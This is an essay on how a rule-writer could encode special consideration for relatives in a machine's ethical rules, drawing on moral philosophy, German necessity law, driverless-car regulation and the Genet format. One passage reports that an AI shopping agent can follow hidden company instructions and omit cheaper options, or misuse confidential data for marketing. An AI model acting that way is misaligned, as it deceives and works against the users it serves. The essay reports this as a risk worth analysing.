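Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a book first published in 1982, proposed a compromise called the agent-centered prerogative. It lets people give their own projects and commitments more weight than an impartial observer would. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restates the idea as a comparison. Suppose the agent would rather do *S* than the impartially best act, *O*. Let *L* be what others lose if he does *S* instead of *O*, and *G* what he gains. Consequentialism permits *S* only if *L* ≤ *G*. The prerogative permits it if

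*L* ≤ *M* × *G*

where *M* is a fixed number greater than 1. The agent may always do *O* instead, because he doesn't have to use the multiplier.

We can test the formula on the standard cases by counting the relative's survival as a gain to the agent, since personal ties are among his commitments. With the values from the HERA examples (10 for a life, 6 for a broken leg and 1 for a bruise) and *M* set to 10, the right-hand side is 100. The agent may save his relative in Case 6, where the stranger's death is a loss of 10, and could do so even if five strangers died, for a loss of 50. The formula also permits Case 5b, where the loss is only 1. But it permits Case 5a too, where the loss is 6, and would let the agent use up to ten strangers as shields even if they all died. Lowering *M* to 1 would rule out most of those deaths but would still permit the broken leg, because 6 is less than 10.

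*L* measures how much others lose, whether or not the agent caused the loss. Kagan illustrates the problem with a rich uncle. Most people think that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so *M* has to be large enough for a gain of $10,000 to outweigh the loss of a life. But someone who kills his uncle to inherit $10,000 gains the same amount and causes the same loss. Any value of *M* that permits people to keep their $10,000 therefore also permits the murder.

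The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* argues that prerogatives need a separate rule against doing harm, which Scheffler was unwilling to add. It then asks whether a large enough loss to the agent could outweigh that rule. Perhaps it could, but the loss would have to be greater than one that outweighs a duty to help. To avoid losing both legs, someone might be allowed to let a stranger die, but not to kill one.

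A prerogative also cannot explain why a father must save his daughter, because it only gives him permission. That requires a stronger duty toward her. In the encyclopedia's numerical example, a person may prefer one unit of his own good to as many as ten units for a stranger, and his duty to benefit his child is five times as strong as his duty to benefit a stranger. He may then prefer one unit for himself to only two for his child. In this example, kinship limits what the father may keep for himself and does not affect what he may do to strangers.

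### How much harm an outsider may suffer

Jonathan Quong accepts that prerogatives sometimes extend to doing harm, and he tries to say where they stop. In an interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he discusses Robert Nozick's example of someone who has been thrown from a height and will crush you when he lands, but whom you can vaporize with a ray gun. The falling man has done nothing wrong, but many people think you may fire. Quong agrees, because he thinks morality has to leave people some room to give their own lives extra weight.

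Quong limits this permission with a distinction he credits to Warren Quinn. Harm is *eliminative* if the agent would have been fine had the victim not been there, and *opportunistic* if the agent benefits from the victim's presence. Vaporizing the falling man is eliminative, but grabbing a bystander as a shield against a projectile is opportunistic, and Quong thinks the permission does not cover it.

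This rules out Case 5a. It does not forbid the shove in Case 5b, which is eliminative because the agent would reach his relative just as well on an empty street. But Quong's permission does not clearly cover the shove. In the interview he bases the permission on the weight people may give to their own lives, and the stranger in Case 5b, unlike the falling man, is only in the way and isn't a threat to anyone.

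Case 5b as described hardly needs a prerogative, because anyone may inflict a bruise to save a life. *Authority and Harm* classifies preventing a much greater harm as an agent-neutral justification and protecting loved ones as an agent-relative one. Kinship could matter if the shove did more damage.

Lazar makes this point with another meteor, which a woman can deflect away from someone, though fragments will hit a bystander. If the harm to the bystander is small enough, she must deflect it even if both people are strangers. Lazar argues that she may cause more harm to save someone she loves, because she has stronger reasons to save that person and because letting them die would also betray the relationship. By this reasoning, a father might be allowed to break a stranger's leg in Case 5b when a passer-by would not be.

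Lazar goes further and argues that she may even kill. He compares three choices:

1. She can save five strangers by deflecting a meteor onto one bystander. She should.
2. She can save either her daughter or five strangers. She should save her daughter.
3. She can save her daughter by deflecting a meteor onto one bystander. If saving her daughter matters more than saving five, and saving five matters more than not killing one, she should do this too.

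He illustrates the argument with numbers that he admits are arbitrary. For each person, he adds a value for that person's interests to a value for the woman killing them or letting them die. Her reasons against killing the bystander total 100 + 900 = 1,000, her reasons to save the five total 5 × (100 + 110) = 1,050, and her reasons to save her daughter total 200 + 900 = 1,100.

The second step is the weakest. Lazar concedes that he has no conclusive argument that the mother *must* save her daughter. If she merely *may*, the conclusion is harder to reach, because permissions are not always transitive. In an example Lazar adapts from Frances Kamm, you may miss an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may play golf instead of taking that risk, but you may not miss the appointment to play golf.

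Lazar thinks he can answer the golf example, since the risk of the rescue explains why you may play golf, while the cost to the mother is the same in both of her choices. He takes another problem more seriously. A woman may save herself instead of ten strangers, and she may divert two meteors from ten strangers even if this kills two other people. But she surely may not kill two people to save herself. The first permission seems to exist because she cannot be morally required to sacrifice her life, and we can infer little from it about whom she may kill to survive. The mother's permission to save her daughter instead of the five might be of the same kind.

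McMahan (2013), in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, raises a different objection. In Lazar's examples, the woman redirects an existing danger. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to save one's child by setting off an explosion that kills a bystander, because this creates a new danger. A shove also creates a new danger, so McMahan's objection applies to Case 5b if the shove would kill the stranger. He allows that parents might be an exception. A mother might be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child would not be permitted to do the same to save himself. McMahan doesn't think this exception could extend to weaker ties, such as those between neighbors.

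In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says that some killings are more wrongful than others, and that duties to loved ones can justify only the less wrongful kinds. Opportunistic killings, which use the victim, are among the worse kinds. If the meteor would explode and kill the daughter unless it landed on somebody, deflecting it onto a bystander would be opportunistic, and Lazar thinks a duty to save a single loved one could not justify it. This case has the same structure as Case 5a, except that the outcome is fatal. So even a philosopher who defends harming innocent people for the sake of a loved one rejects using someone as a human shield when it would kill them.

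Impartialists can reach the same verdict without mentioning family. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) argues from Kant that machines should respect the rights that public law has settled before they act on disputed ethical preferences. Those rights include a right not to be forced to die to help others, which protects the stranger in Case 5a. Wright's argument also counts against building Lazar's permission to kill into a machine, since reasonable people disagree about it and a mistake would harm a bystander. On this view, a rule-writer who is unsure about a grave version of Case 5b should check the law.

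### How German criminal law handles the family tie

Germany's Criminal Code has two rules on necessity, only one of which depends on family ties. The English translation of both on the government portal Gesetze im Internet includes amendments up to November 2021 and may lag behind the German text.

Section 34 is a justification, so a person who meets its conditions does not act unlawfully. They must face a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honor, property or another legal interest, have no other way to avert it, and act to protect "themselves or another". The interest they protect must substantially outweigh the one they harm, and the act must be "an adequate means to avert the danger".

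Section 35 of the German Criminal Code provides an excuse. The act remains unlawful, but the person who commits it "acts without guilt". The excuse covers only someone who is protecting himself or "a relative or close person" from a danger to life, limb or liberty. It does not require the good to outweigh the harm.

The difference shows up when the shove in Case 5b has more serious consequences:

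| Result of the shove | A relative was in danger | A stranger was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander gets a bruise | Justified under section 34 | Justified under section 34 |
| The bystander dies | Unlawful, but excused under section 35 | Unlawful, and not excused under section 35 |

Anyone may shove the bystander aside to save a life, because a life substantially outweighs a bruise. Killing him to save a life is unlawful, since one life does not substantially outweigh another, but the law doesn't punish a person who does it to save a relative and meets the other conditions. Kinship removes guilt for the killing without making it lawful, and it makes no difference to the shove. Lazar's argument would justify some of these killings.

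Case 5a is less clear. A life may well outweigh a broken leg, but a court would have to decide whether dragging someone in front of a car is an "adequate means". If the court decides it is not, section 35 could still excuse the act, because its wording does not distinguish between using a bystander and knocking him aside. The excuse can therefore cover an act that Quong's permission does not.

The excuse does not apply if the law can expect the person to accept the danger, in particular because he caused it or because he has a "special legal relationship", as a soldier or firefighter might. A father who sent his daughter into the road to fetch a ball might lose the excuse, although a court could still reduce his sentence. That reduction is not available to a person whose special legal relationship required him to accept the danger. If an agent knocks down a bystander because he wrongly believes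 that a parked van is about to hit his sister, Section 35 allows punishment only if he could have avoided the mistake, and the court must then reduce the penalty.

Article 18 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) covers anyone who commits an offense to save "himself or another" from immediate danger, without requiring a family tie. It reduces the penalty if the person could reasonably have been expected to give up the endangered interest; otherwise, there is no offense. A Swiss court could consider a family tie when deciding what was reasonable. A rule-writer who copies the German list of relatives is therefore making a choice, since the Swiss article has no such list.

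Case 6 falls under a different rule because the stranger is harmed by the agent's failure to act. Under section 13 of the German code, failing to prevent a death can count as causing it only if the person was legally responsible for preventing it. Parents are the standard example. A father who saves his small daughter instead of a stranger has not killed the stranger, but he may be liable for his daughter's death if he saves the stranger instead.

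### Permission, duty or excused prohibition

Whoever writes the exemption now has to choose among three statuses for an act that harms or abandons a stranger for the sake of a relative. They require different outputs from the program:

| Status | Before the choice | If the agent acts | If the agent holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Both options are open | No breach | No breach |
| Duty | The agent must act | No breach | Breach |
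| Prohibition with an excuse | The agent must not act | Breach without blame | No breach |

A permission alone does not determine what the machine should do. If the rule for Case 6 permits the agent to save his relative, a robot that flips a coin and one that always saves the stranger both comply. The program needs some other basis for choosing between permitted acts, such as a goal or its owner's wishes. Numerical weights make permissions harder to encode, because a program that always picks the highest score treats the better option as a duty. Kagan finds the same problem in Thomas Nagel's attempt to explain why people may put their own interests first. If the agent's personal reasons outweigh the impartial ones, it is hard to see how he could still be free to sacrifice his own interests.

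A duty specifies what the machine must do, but it has to be possible to fulfill. If both people in the road are the agent's daughters, a rule that he must save each endangered relative gives him two duties when he has time to fulfill only one. The program should require him to save one of them without specifying which. A duty is easiest to defend for parents in Case 6, where Lazar's moral argument and section 13 support the same conclusion. In Case 5b, a duty would force the agent to hurt a bystander, which is reasonable if the injury is a bruise but much harder to defend if the bystander would die.

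A prohibition with an excuse needs two separate outputs, one about the act and one about the person. In the lines below, A harms a bystander C to save B:

```
forbidden(harm(A,C)) if not justified(harm(A,C))
excused(A,harm(A,C)) if forbidden(harm(A,C)) and close(B,A)
                        and grave_danger(B) and no_other_way
                        and not must_accept_danger(A)
```

The second rule follows section 35 and does not change the first rule's verdict. A program that judges what people have done can use both rules, but one that chooses what to do next should use only the first. If it looked for the act that would earn the least blame, it would score "forbidden but excused" as highly as "permitted", and would plan forbidden acts that the law only excuses.

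Planning also removes much of the case for the excuse. The excuse in Section 35 depends on what the law could expect of this person in these circumstances, and the standard is lenient partly because few people could watch their child die and do nothing. A programmer who writes a rule months in advance is under no such pressure and has time to consider whether the bystander should bear the harm.

Whether an attack is excused or permitted also affects the bystander's right to resist. The German code defines self-defense as action necessary to avert a present *unlawful* attack. An excused attack is still unlawful, so a bystander being dragged in front of a car may fight back, and others may help him. If the rule-writer recorded the excuse as a permission, a machine that protects bystanders could wrongly conclude that it had no right to intervene.

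An excuse also does not pass from one person to another. The code punishes anyone who intentionally induces or helps another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, and under section 29 each participant's punishment depends on his own guilt. A father who drags a stranger in front of his daughter to shield her may go unpunished, while a friend with no tie to her who told him to do it could face a penalty. A machine that recommends the act is in the friend's position, because it lacks the relationship that excuses the father.

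## Defining relative and danger, and deciding whose relatives count

The family exemption depends on two conditions, `relative(B,A)` and `in_danger(B)`, that a program cannot check until someone defines them. "Relative" is harder to define when the agent is a machine, since a machine has no family.

### A relation between two people

Suppose a program has this family record, in which `parent(X,Y)` means that X is a parent of Y:

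```
parent(Rosa,Ben)     parent(Rosa,Ivy)     married(Rosa,Karl)
sibling(X,Y) if parent(Z,X) and parent(Z,Y) and X ≠ Y
```

The program can determine whether Ben is a relative only in relation to a particular person, because the record contains no such fact about Ben alone. It can work out that Ben is Ivy's brother, and it will find no tie between Ben and a passer-by named Omar. If Ben is standing in front of a car, Ivy's push is Case 3 and Omar's is Case 4, even though both pushes cause Ben the same injury.

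The writer also has to limit how far family ties extend. If every relative of a relative counted, Ivy would be related to her stepfather Karl, Karl's sister, the sister's husband and the husband's cousins, and a few more marriages could make her related to most of a town.

### Blood, law and closeness

Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) sets the limit with a closed list. Section 11 counts the following people as relatives:

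- relations by blood or marriage in the direct line, such as parents, grandchildren and parents-in-law
- spouses, life partners and fiancés
- siblings, the spouses or life partners of siblings, and the siblings of a spouse or life partner
- foster parents and foster children

A tie by marriage still counts after the marriage ends, so Karl would remain Ivy's relative if he and Rosa divorced. The definition excludes aunts, uncles and cousins because they are not in the direct line. It also excludes unmarried partners, unless they are engaged or have a registered partnership.

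Section 35, which excuses some acts that protect family, adds the open term "close person". Section 11 doesn't define it, so courts have to decide whom it covers. Three people show how much the choice of definition matters:

| Person in danger | By blood | By section 11 | By closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step-parent who raised the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brother the agent hasn't spoken to in twenty years | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
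| A lifelong friend | No | No | Yes |

If a tie matters because of a good relationship or a history of reliance, the definition by blood misclassifies all three people. Someone who thinks family roles create duties regardless of affection would still include the brother. The German excuse covers all three because it accepts either a listed relative or a close person. A definition this broad suits an excuse better than a rule that tells a machine in advance whom to favor.

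Closeness fits the moral reasons best but is the hardest to check. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, gives a formula for how much a chatbot should favor a user it knows, and the same formula could serve as a crude measure of closeness. The program stores a trust score *τ* between 0 and 1 and a count *d* of the user's turns in conversation, and calculates

*g* = *τ*(1 − *e*^(−*d*/12))

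Trust rises when the user writes long messages or mentions something the two have talked about before. It never falls, a simplification that Cochinescu says is deliberate. If the formula were applied to people, it would leave the estranged brother's score where it was twenty years ago and might rank a talkative colleague above a quiet father.

*Eigenism* (2026) argues that concern for others should vary with how connected we are to them, which gives special weight to children, friends and communities without making us indifferent to anyone else. This avoids a sharp line between relatives and strangers. But `relative(B,A)` has to be true or false, so the rule's writer would still have to choose a cutoff or replace the condition with a numerical weight.

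A practical compromise is to start from a closed list and let the agent add or remove names in advance. Ivy could add her oldest friend and remove a brother she no longer speaks to. A program can check such a list instantly, and nobody can get onto it by claiming friendship during an emergency.

### How likely the harm has to be

Everyone near a road is in some danger, so `in_danger(B)` needs a threshold. Let *h* be the harm that the push causes, *H* the harm it might prevent, and *p* the probability that it prevents that harm. The agent should push when

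*pH* > *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h*/*H*

If a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Neither a car that would have missed anyway nor a push that comes too late adds to *p*, so this one condition can replace both `in_danger` and `clears` in the two-line program.

At the threshold, the agent bruises 200 people for every life he saves, and each of them exchanges a 1-in-200 risk of death for a bruise. If these values reflect what people care about, a reasonable person facing a risk higher than that would accept the push, so hypothetical consent can justify it as it does in Case 3.

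The argument doesn't carry over to Case 5b, because there the stranger is bruised to protect the relative. A rule-writer could set a larger margin for that case, such as *pH* > 10*h*, which raises the threshold to 5 percent. The "substantially outweighs" test in section 34 of the *Criminal Code* requires a similar margin and takes into account "the degree of the danger".

The result depends heavily on *H*. The earlier HERA examples gave a life a value of 10 and a bruise a value of 1, which was enough when outcomes were certain. With those values, the threshold would be 10 percent, and a father would have to stand by while a car had a 9 percent chance of killing his daughter. Once probabilities matter, the numbers have to reflect how much worse one harm is than another, not just which is worse.

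Under the formula, whether an act is right depends on the agent's evidence, even if that evidence is misleading. In the earlier case of the parked van, the agent was right to push his sister if his evidence supported a 3 percent chance that the push would save her life, even though she was never in danger. A robot whose camera showed an empty driver's seat might estimate the chance at 0.1 percent, in which case it should not push her.

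So far, the formula compares pushing with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could shout instead, at no cost, and that a shout would work in a fraction *s* of the cases in which a push would. The push is then worth its bruise only for the remaining cases, so the condition becomes

*p*(1 − *s*)*H* > *h*

| How often a shout would work when a push would | Threshold for pushing |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% |
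| 50% of the time | 1% |
| 90% of the time | 5% |
| 99% of the time | 50% |
| Always | Never push |

An agent with time to shout and then push should shout first. If the person in the road doesn't react, perhaps because she is wearing headphones, another shout is unlikely to help and the threshold for pushing falls back toward 0.5 percent. The formulas don't include kinship, so a father and a passer-by with the same evidence should push at the same moment.

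### Mistaking strangers for relatives

A program that uses kinship also has to recognize who is in the road. Suppose 5 percent of the people an agent meets are relatives. A recognition system flags 95 percent of relatives correctly (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of strangers unflagged (its specificity). For 2,000 people, the results would be:

| | Flagged as a relative | Not flagged | Total |
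|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Strangers | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Half of the people the system flags are strangers, because it wrongly flags one stranger in twenty and there are nineteen times as many strangers as relatives. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, since 95 of the 195 people flagged would still be strangers. Raising specificity to 99 percent would help much more, by cutting the number of strangers flagged from 95 to 19. On a city street where only one person in a thousand is a relative, the original system would be right about fewer than 2 in 100 of the people it flagged.

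How much these mistakes matter depends on what the rule lets an agent do for a relative. Under the two-line program, mistaking a stranger for a relative only allows a rescue that should have been allowed anyway. Missing the five relatives is worse, because the program then forbids the push that would save them.

Mistakes in Case 5b are more serious if kinship permits greater harm to a bystander. Suppose a rule lets an agent break a bystander's leg to save a relative but not to save a stranger. If relatives and strangers are equally likely to need saving, and the agent cannot tell them apart, half of the legs it breaks will be to save strangers, which the rule forbids.

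The system does better when there is independent evidence that a relative is present, which a robot could get from a phone the relative carries. If exactly one of the two people in Case 6 is a relative and the system's errors are independent, it identifies the right person about 90 percent of the time, picks the wrong one 0.25 percent of the time, and otherwise flags both or neither.

### Whose family counts when a machine acts

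If A is a robot, `relative(B,A)` is false for everyone, and an exemption for relatives never applies. A designer could accept this result and have the robot treat everyone alike. Otherwise, the exemption has to depend on someone else's family ties, either the user's or everyone's.

Counting everyone's family ties does little to settle Case 6, because both people in the road are probably somebody's relatives. If the robot gave extra weight to each grieving relative, it would favor people with large families over people who live alone. If it gave every family the same weight, the ties would cancel out.

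If a rule protects the user's relatives, its verdict depends on who the user is. Rautenbach and Keet give the example of a smart home that detects domestic abuse between parents. The home may call the police if it reasons on behalf of the family, but may protect the abusive husband by not calling if it reasons on his behalf. Their format for ethical theories includes a link to information about the user's relationships, so a program could look up that the victim is the husband's wife. A rule that protects the user's relatives would then favor calling the police, while one that protects the user would not. A rule-writer therefore has to specify what happens when the user is the source of the danger.

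Rautenbach and Keet let a person, a family or a business fill this role, but not the machine itself. They acknowledge that this puts one party's interests ahead of other people's. They argue that a machine acting for itself could be more objective but would be harder to blame for what it did.

A machine could also have special duties because of its job. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes IEEE 7007, an industry standard that defines a shared vocabulary for robot ethics. The standard's Agent Role category attaches rights and obligations to whoever fills a role. An agent acting as a caregiver, for example, is responsible for protecting the person who depends on it. A condition such as `in_care_of(B,A)` can be true of a robot, and it would give a care robot a reason to save its own patient in Case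 6 without any reference to family.

### How far a machine may favor its user

Lawyers have begun to discuss a similar loyalty in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to their users except when doing so would break the law. On that view, a robot could save its user's daughter over the stranger in Case 6 if no law forbids it. It could not use the stranger as a shield in Case 5a if the law prohibits that.

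*AI Agents and the Law* also warns that companies can give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. Its example is a shopping assistant that leaves out cheaper options because the platform prefers certain sellers. A rescue robot in a shopping mall could have a similar conflict if the owner told it to put customers before passers-by. Even without such instructions, an agent may serve its user badly, for example by using confidential information for personalized marketing (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). A user would want an agent to protect a list of the people they would most want to save.

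Loyalty to the user does not by itself protect anyone else. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which studies how to train AI agents to protect users' interests, includes a prompt that instructs the agent to work out what the user wants, then consider which information from others may be biased, what to keep private, and which decision best advances the user's long-term interests. Those questions suit a price negotiation, but a robot that considered only these in Case 5a would have no reason to spare the stranger.

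Cochinescu suggests limiting a chatbot's partiality by guaranteeing every user a minimum of service and letting only the surplus go disproportionately to established users. In one example, an established user has a weight of 0.77, a newcomer 0.03 and a third user 0.25. Of eight opportunities for the program to start a conversation, the established user gets six, the third user two and the newcomer none, but the newcomer still gets the full minimum. Cochinescu also caps the surplus and requires the program to disclose its partiality.

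In tests on simulated relationships, partiality still made the first version's answers to familiar users less relevant, because the answers included material from past conversations. A revised version matched the unmodified model's quality on one set of test questions and scored higher on another.

For physical harm, the guaranteed minimum could include not being used as a shield, which would rule out Case 5a however close the relative is. The minimum can't settle Case 6, where the robot can rescue only one person and has no surplus to divide. If the minimum includes being rescued, the robot can't provide it to both people.

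### Moral communities

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) call the people whose welfare a machine should consider its moral community. A system is *inclusive* if it has an explicit model of every member, *selective* if it models only some, and *exclusive* if it models none. A model of a member includes the situations that person might be in and how good each would be for them.

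The machine then plans its actions under a moral principle. In a version of the Golden Rule, no member may lose more than a set tolerance. In a utilitarian version, the machine must choose an action whose total value for all members is within a set tolerance of the best available total. With a tolerance of 2 and the values from the HERA examples, the Golden Rule allows the bruise in Case 5b (a loss of 1) but forbids the broken leg in Case 5a (a loss of 6). If doing nothing is the only alternative, the utilitarian version requires the shield even in Case 5a, because saving the relative is worth 10 and the total is therefore 4 higher, which exceeds the tolerance.

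A robot that modeled only its user's family would leave the stranger's broken leg out of both calculations, so both principles would permit the shield. A rule-writer who wants the robot to favor relatives should therefore include everyone in the moral community and add the preference separately.

No plan is acceptable under the Golden Rule in Case 6, because whichever person the robot passes over loses far more than 2. Nashed and colleagues consider such failures to find a plan useful, because they make designers reconsider whether a machine should be doing the job. But this helps only if the designers discover the problem before the robot is on the street.

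Another of their principles comes from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they didn't know their own circumstances. The principle limits how much better or worse the machine may fare than others whose situations differ only in facts the veil hides. A designer could adapt it to rescues by hiding who is related to the user. A robot that always saved the user's relative over a stranger would then violate the principle, because the relative would have much better prospects.

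Nashed and colleagues tested the principles in a simulation of cars merging into a single lane, in which a car with the right of way could either let another car in or keep going. With a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always let the other in and the Golden Rule car always kept going. People who agree about who belongs to the moral community can therefore still disagree about what to do.

Modeling everyone also takes time. With four other cars and about 100 possible states for each, the program produced a plan in under a second. But the computation grows quickly as designers add people and detail, so a robot on a crowded sidewalk would have to simplify its model.

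### Driverless cars

When a family rides in its own driverless car, protecting the passengers means protecting the owner's relatives. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents about cars that must choose between their passengers and pedestrians. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

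In another survey, 259 people considered such a sacrifice, some of them imagining a family member in the car with them. Participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car than when they imagined riding alone, but still above the midpoint of the scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was only 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Because participants imagined dying alongside their relative, these figures don't separate concern for family from concern for themselves.

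In a survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not require it to minimize casualties and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars, though they add that public attitudes may change. Nashed and colleagues doubt that crowdsourced answers are specific enough to guide the design of a particular system, and recommend talking to the people it will affect.

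A car that favored its owner's relatives would protect them only when that car was involved. If all cars had this setting, the owner's daughter would be safer around that car but less safe around nearly every other car, whose settings would not count her as a relative.

In *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Kinship isn't among its examples, and being the owner's daughter is a relation to the owner, not a feature she has on her own. But two of the commission's other positions weigh against a family setting. The first is that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which protects a bystander on the sidewalk. The second is that programming a car to minimize casualties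 could be justified if it reduces every road user's risk equally, as a vaccination program can benefit everyone before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. A family setting fails this test because it makes some people safer at the expense of others.

The Ethics Commission does not require a car's user to die for others. It also says that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. German law may excuse a human driver who kills one person to save another, but the commission doubts that programmers can turn such after-the-fact judgments into general rules. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car cannot save them all, as in Case 6.

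The commission's report led to Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* describes the act's approach to these dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". The European Union adopted its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, when a risk to life is unavoidable, these rules bar a car from valuing human lives differently based on age, gender, ethnicity, disability or other personal attributes. A court might well treat being the owner's daughter as a personal attribute, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the distinction between features and relations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March, and it is still in force.

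A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on June 24, 2026 (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety procedures, carry out credible tests, monitor cars in use, show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and equip each car with a data storage system. It mentions no requirement about choosing between victims.

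## Why a rule without exceptions fails here

After defining "relative" and "danger", a rule-writer has to choose an encoding. The simplest is a list of rules, each of which applies whenever its topic comes up. Genet, the XML format in which Rautenbach and Keet store ethical theories, works this way and excludes exceptions by design.

### Writing the exemption in Genet

A theory in Genet is a short file. It names the agent on whose behalf the machine reasons, lists the kinds of beings that matter morally, and records whether the theory judges acts by their consequences. It also contains a list of principles, each with the same three attributes as the ban on killing quoted earlier: `morality` (good or bad), `subject` (the agent, the patients or all) and `specification` (a short text naming the act or consequence). A ban on pushing looks like this:

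`<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="push"/>`

The line classifies the father's push in Case 3 as wrong, along with the pointless shove in Case 1. To exempt the father, the writer has to specify a relationship between two people, which `subject` cannot express. The list of beings that matter doesn't help either, because it puts all humans in one category, separate from animals and nature.

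That leaves `specification`, which accepts any text at all:

`<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="harmNonRelative"/>`

This line passes validation, the automatic check that a file follows the format. It would also pass with "harmNonRelative" misspelled, because the check only confirms that the attribute contains text. A reasoning program treats "harmNonRelative" as a single label, with nothing to connect it to a family record or to indicate that harming a non-relative is a kind of harming. Someone would have to define the label elsewhere, in a language with variables for two people, and that definition would contain the real exemption. Even with a perfect definition, the line would forbid the rescue in Case 4 but not the shove in Case 2, because it doesn't mention danger.

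Rautenbach and Keet run into the same difficulty in one of their examples, a file for a train company that follows the Ten Commandments. One principle has "patients" as its subject and "respectParents" as its specification. The commandment is about one's own parents, but the line doesn't specify whose parents, and a train company has no parents.

Genet has one feature that could help, the link that let the smart home look up its user's wife. The link can lead to an ontology (a structured description of things and the relations between them) or, as in one example, to a Facebook page. But a principle has only three attributes, and none of them can hold what the program finds there. Adding a fourth, such as `unless="relativeInDanger"`, would make the file fail validation.

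The writer could instead add a second principle that marks rescuing a relative as good. The father's push would then be bad under one principle and good under the other. Rautenbach and Keet describe a similar conflict, in which an axe murderer asks a man where his mother is, and the man must either lie or reveal where she is. They suggest that a future version could weigh or rank principles. For now, Genet reports the conflict to the user instead of making a decision, which would leave the daughter in the road with a car two seconds away.

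### The erosion argument

Rautenbach and Keet bar exceptions because they think each one invites the next. Suppose a theory forbids lying except to save a life. Someone will ask for a further exception to prevent great harm, then a crime, then public humiliation, then minor harm, until the principle forbids almost nothing.

We can test this argument on a rule whose exception states its reason and its limit: "Pushing someone is wrong unless the push spares that person a clearly greater harm that nothing gentler would prevent." The reason is that the person pushed is better off and would accept the bruise. The exception therefore covers a push that prevents a broken leg, which is clearly worse than a bruise, but not one that prevents a splash of muddy water. Humiliation is a harder case, but the question is still whether the person would rather have the bruise. Requests for further exceptions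 run out because the writer can use that reason to answer most of them, without having to grant each one.

"Unless it would save a life" is easier to erode because it names an instance and leaves out the reason. If lies are acceptable when they prevent something much worse, then extending the exception to other great harms corrects the rule. The family exemption has the same weakness. Someone who exempts relatives in danger will be asked to exempt fiancés, then close friends, then neighbors, and has no good reason to refuse, since any of them might need to be pushed out of the road. These extensions end at Case 4, where the rule should have started. When people keep making reasonable requests to widen an exception, the exception often names the wrong condition.

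A better version of the worry concerns special pleading, which means interpreting one's duties in one's own favor, usually without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains why principles might help. People can adopt a principle before their interests are at stake, and adding self-serving caveats later can come to signify a lack of moral commitment. George Ainslie's research suggests that public resolutions help people stop smoking by blocking the thought that one cigarette won't matter.

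An exemption for one's own family could easily be special pleading, depending on who edits the rules and when. Genet already forbids changes to a theory while the machine is running, and an exception that its writer published months before an emergency can hardly be an excuse invented for it.

Barring exceptions from a rule can also hide them in the definitions of its terms. In Rautenbach and Keet's version of the trolley problem, the commandment against killing forbids diverting a train toward one worker but doesn't forbid leaving five people to die, because they count only direct killing. This limits the principle as much as an exception would, but it isn't written anywhere in the file. "Battery is always wrong" also has no exceptions, but only because the legal definition of battery already excludes contact with consent or privilege. Anyone checking such a rule has to read the definitions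 as carefully as the rule.

### The contradiction in plain logic

Suppose the writer gives up on Genet and states both judgments in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics:

1. If A pushes B, the push is forbidden.
2. If A pushes B, and B is a relative whom the push takes out of danger, the push is not forbidden.

The father's push in Case 3 meets both conditions, so the rules make it both forbidden and not forbidden. The two rules cause no trouble until such a push occurs, so a machine could run for months and then break down in the one situation the second rule is meant to cover.

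The contradiction also undermines the program's other conclusions, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the push is forbidden, then "the push is forbidden or strangers may serve as shields" is also true, since adding an alternative to a true statement keeps it true. But the program has also derived that the push is not forbidden, which rules out the first alternative, so it must conclude that strangers may serve as shields.

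In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy concludes that when two absolute principles conflict in a single case, we must abandon one of them. Someone writing the rules could remove the contradiction by narrowing the first rule to "do not push strangers". But consistency is easy to achieve. Dancy observes that someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers without inconsistency, although the principle doesn't look impartial.

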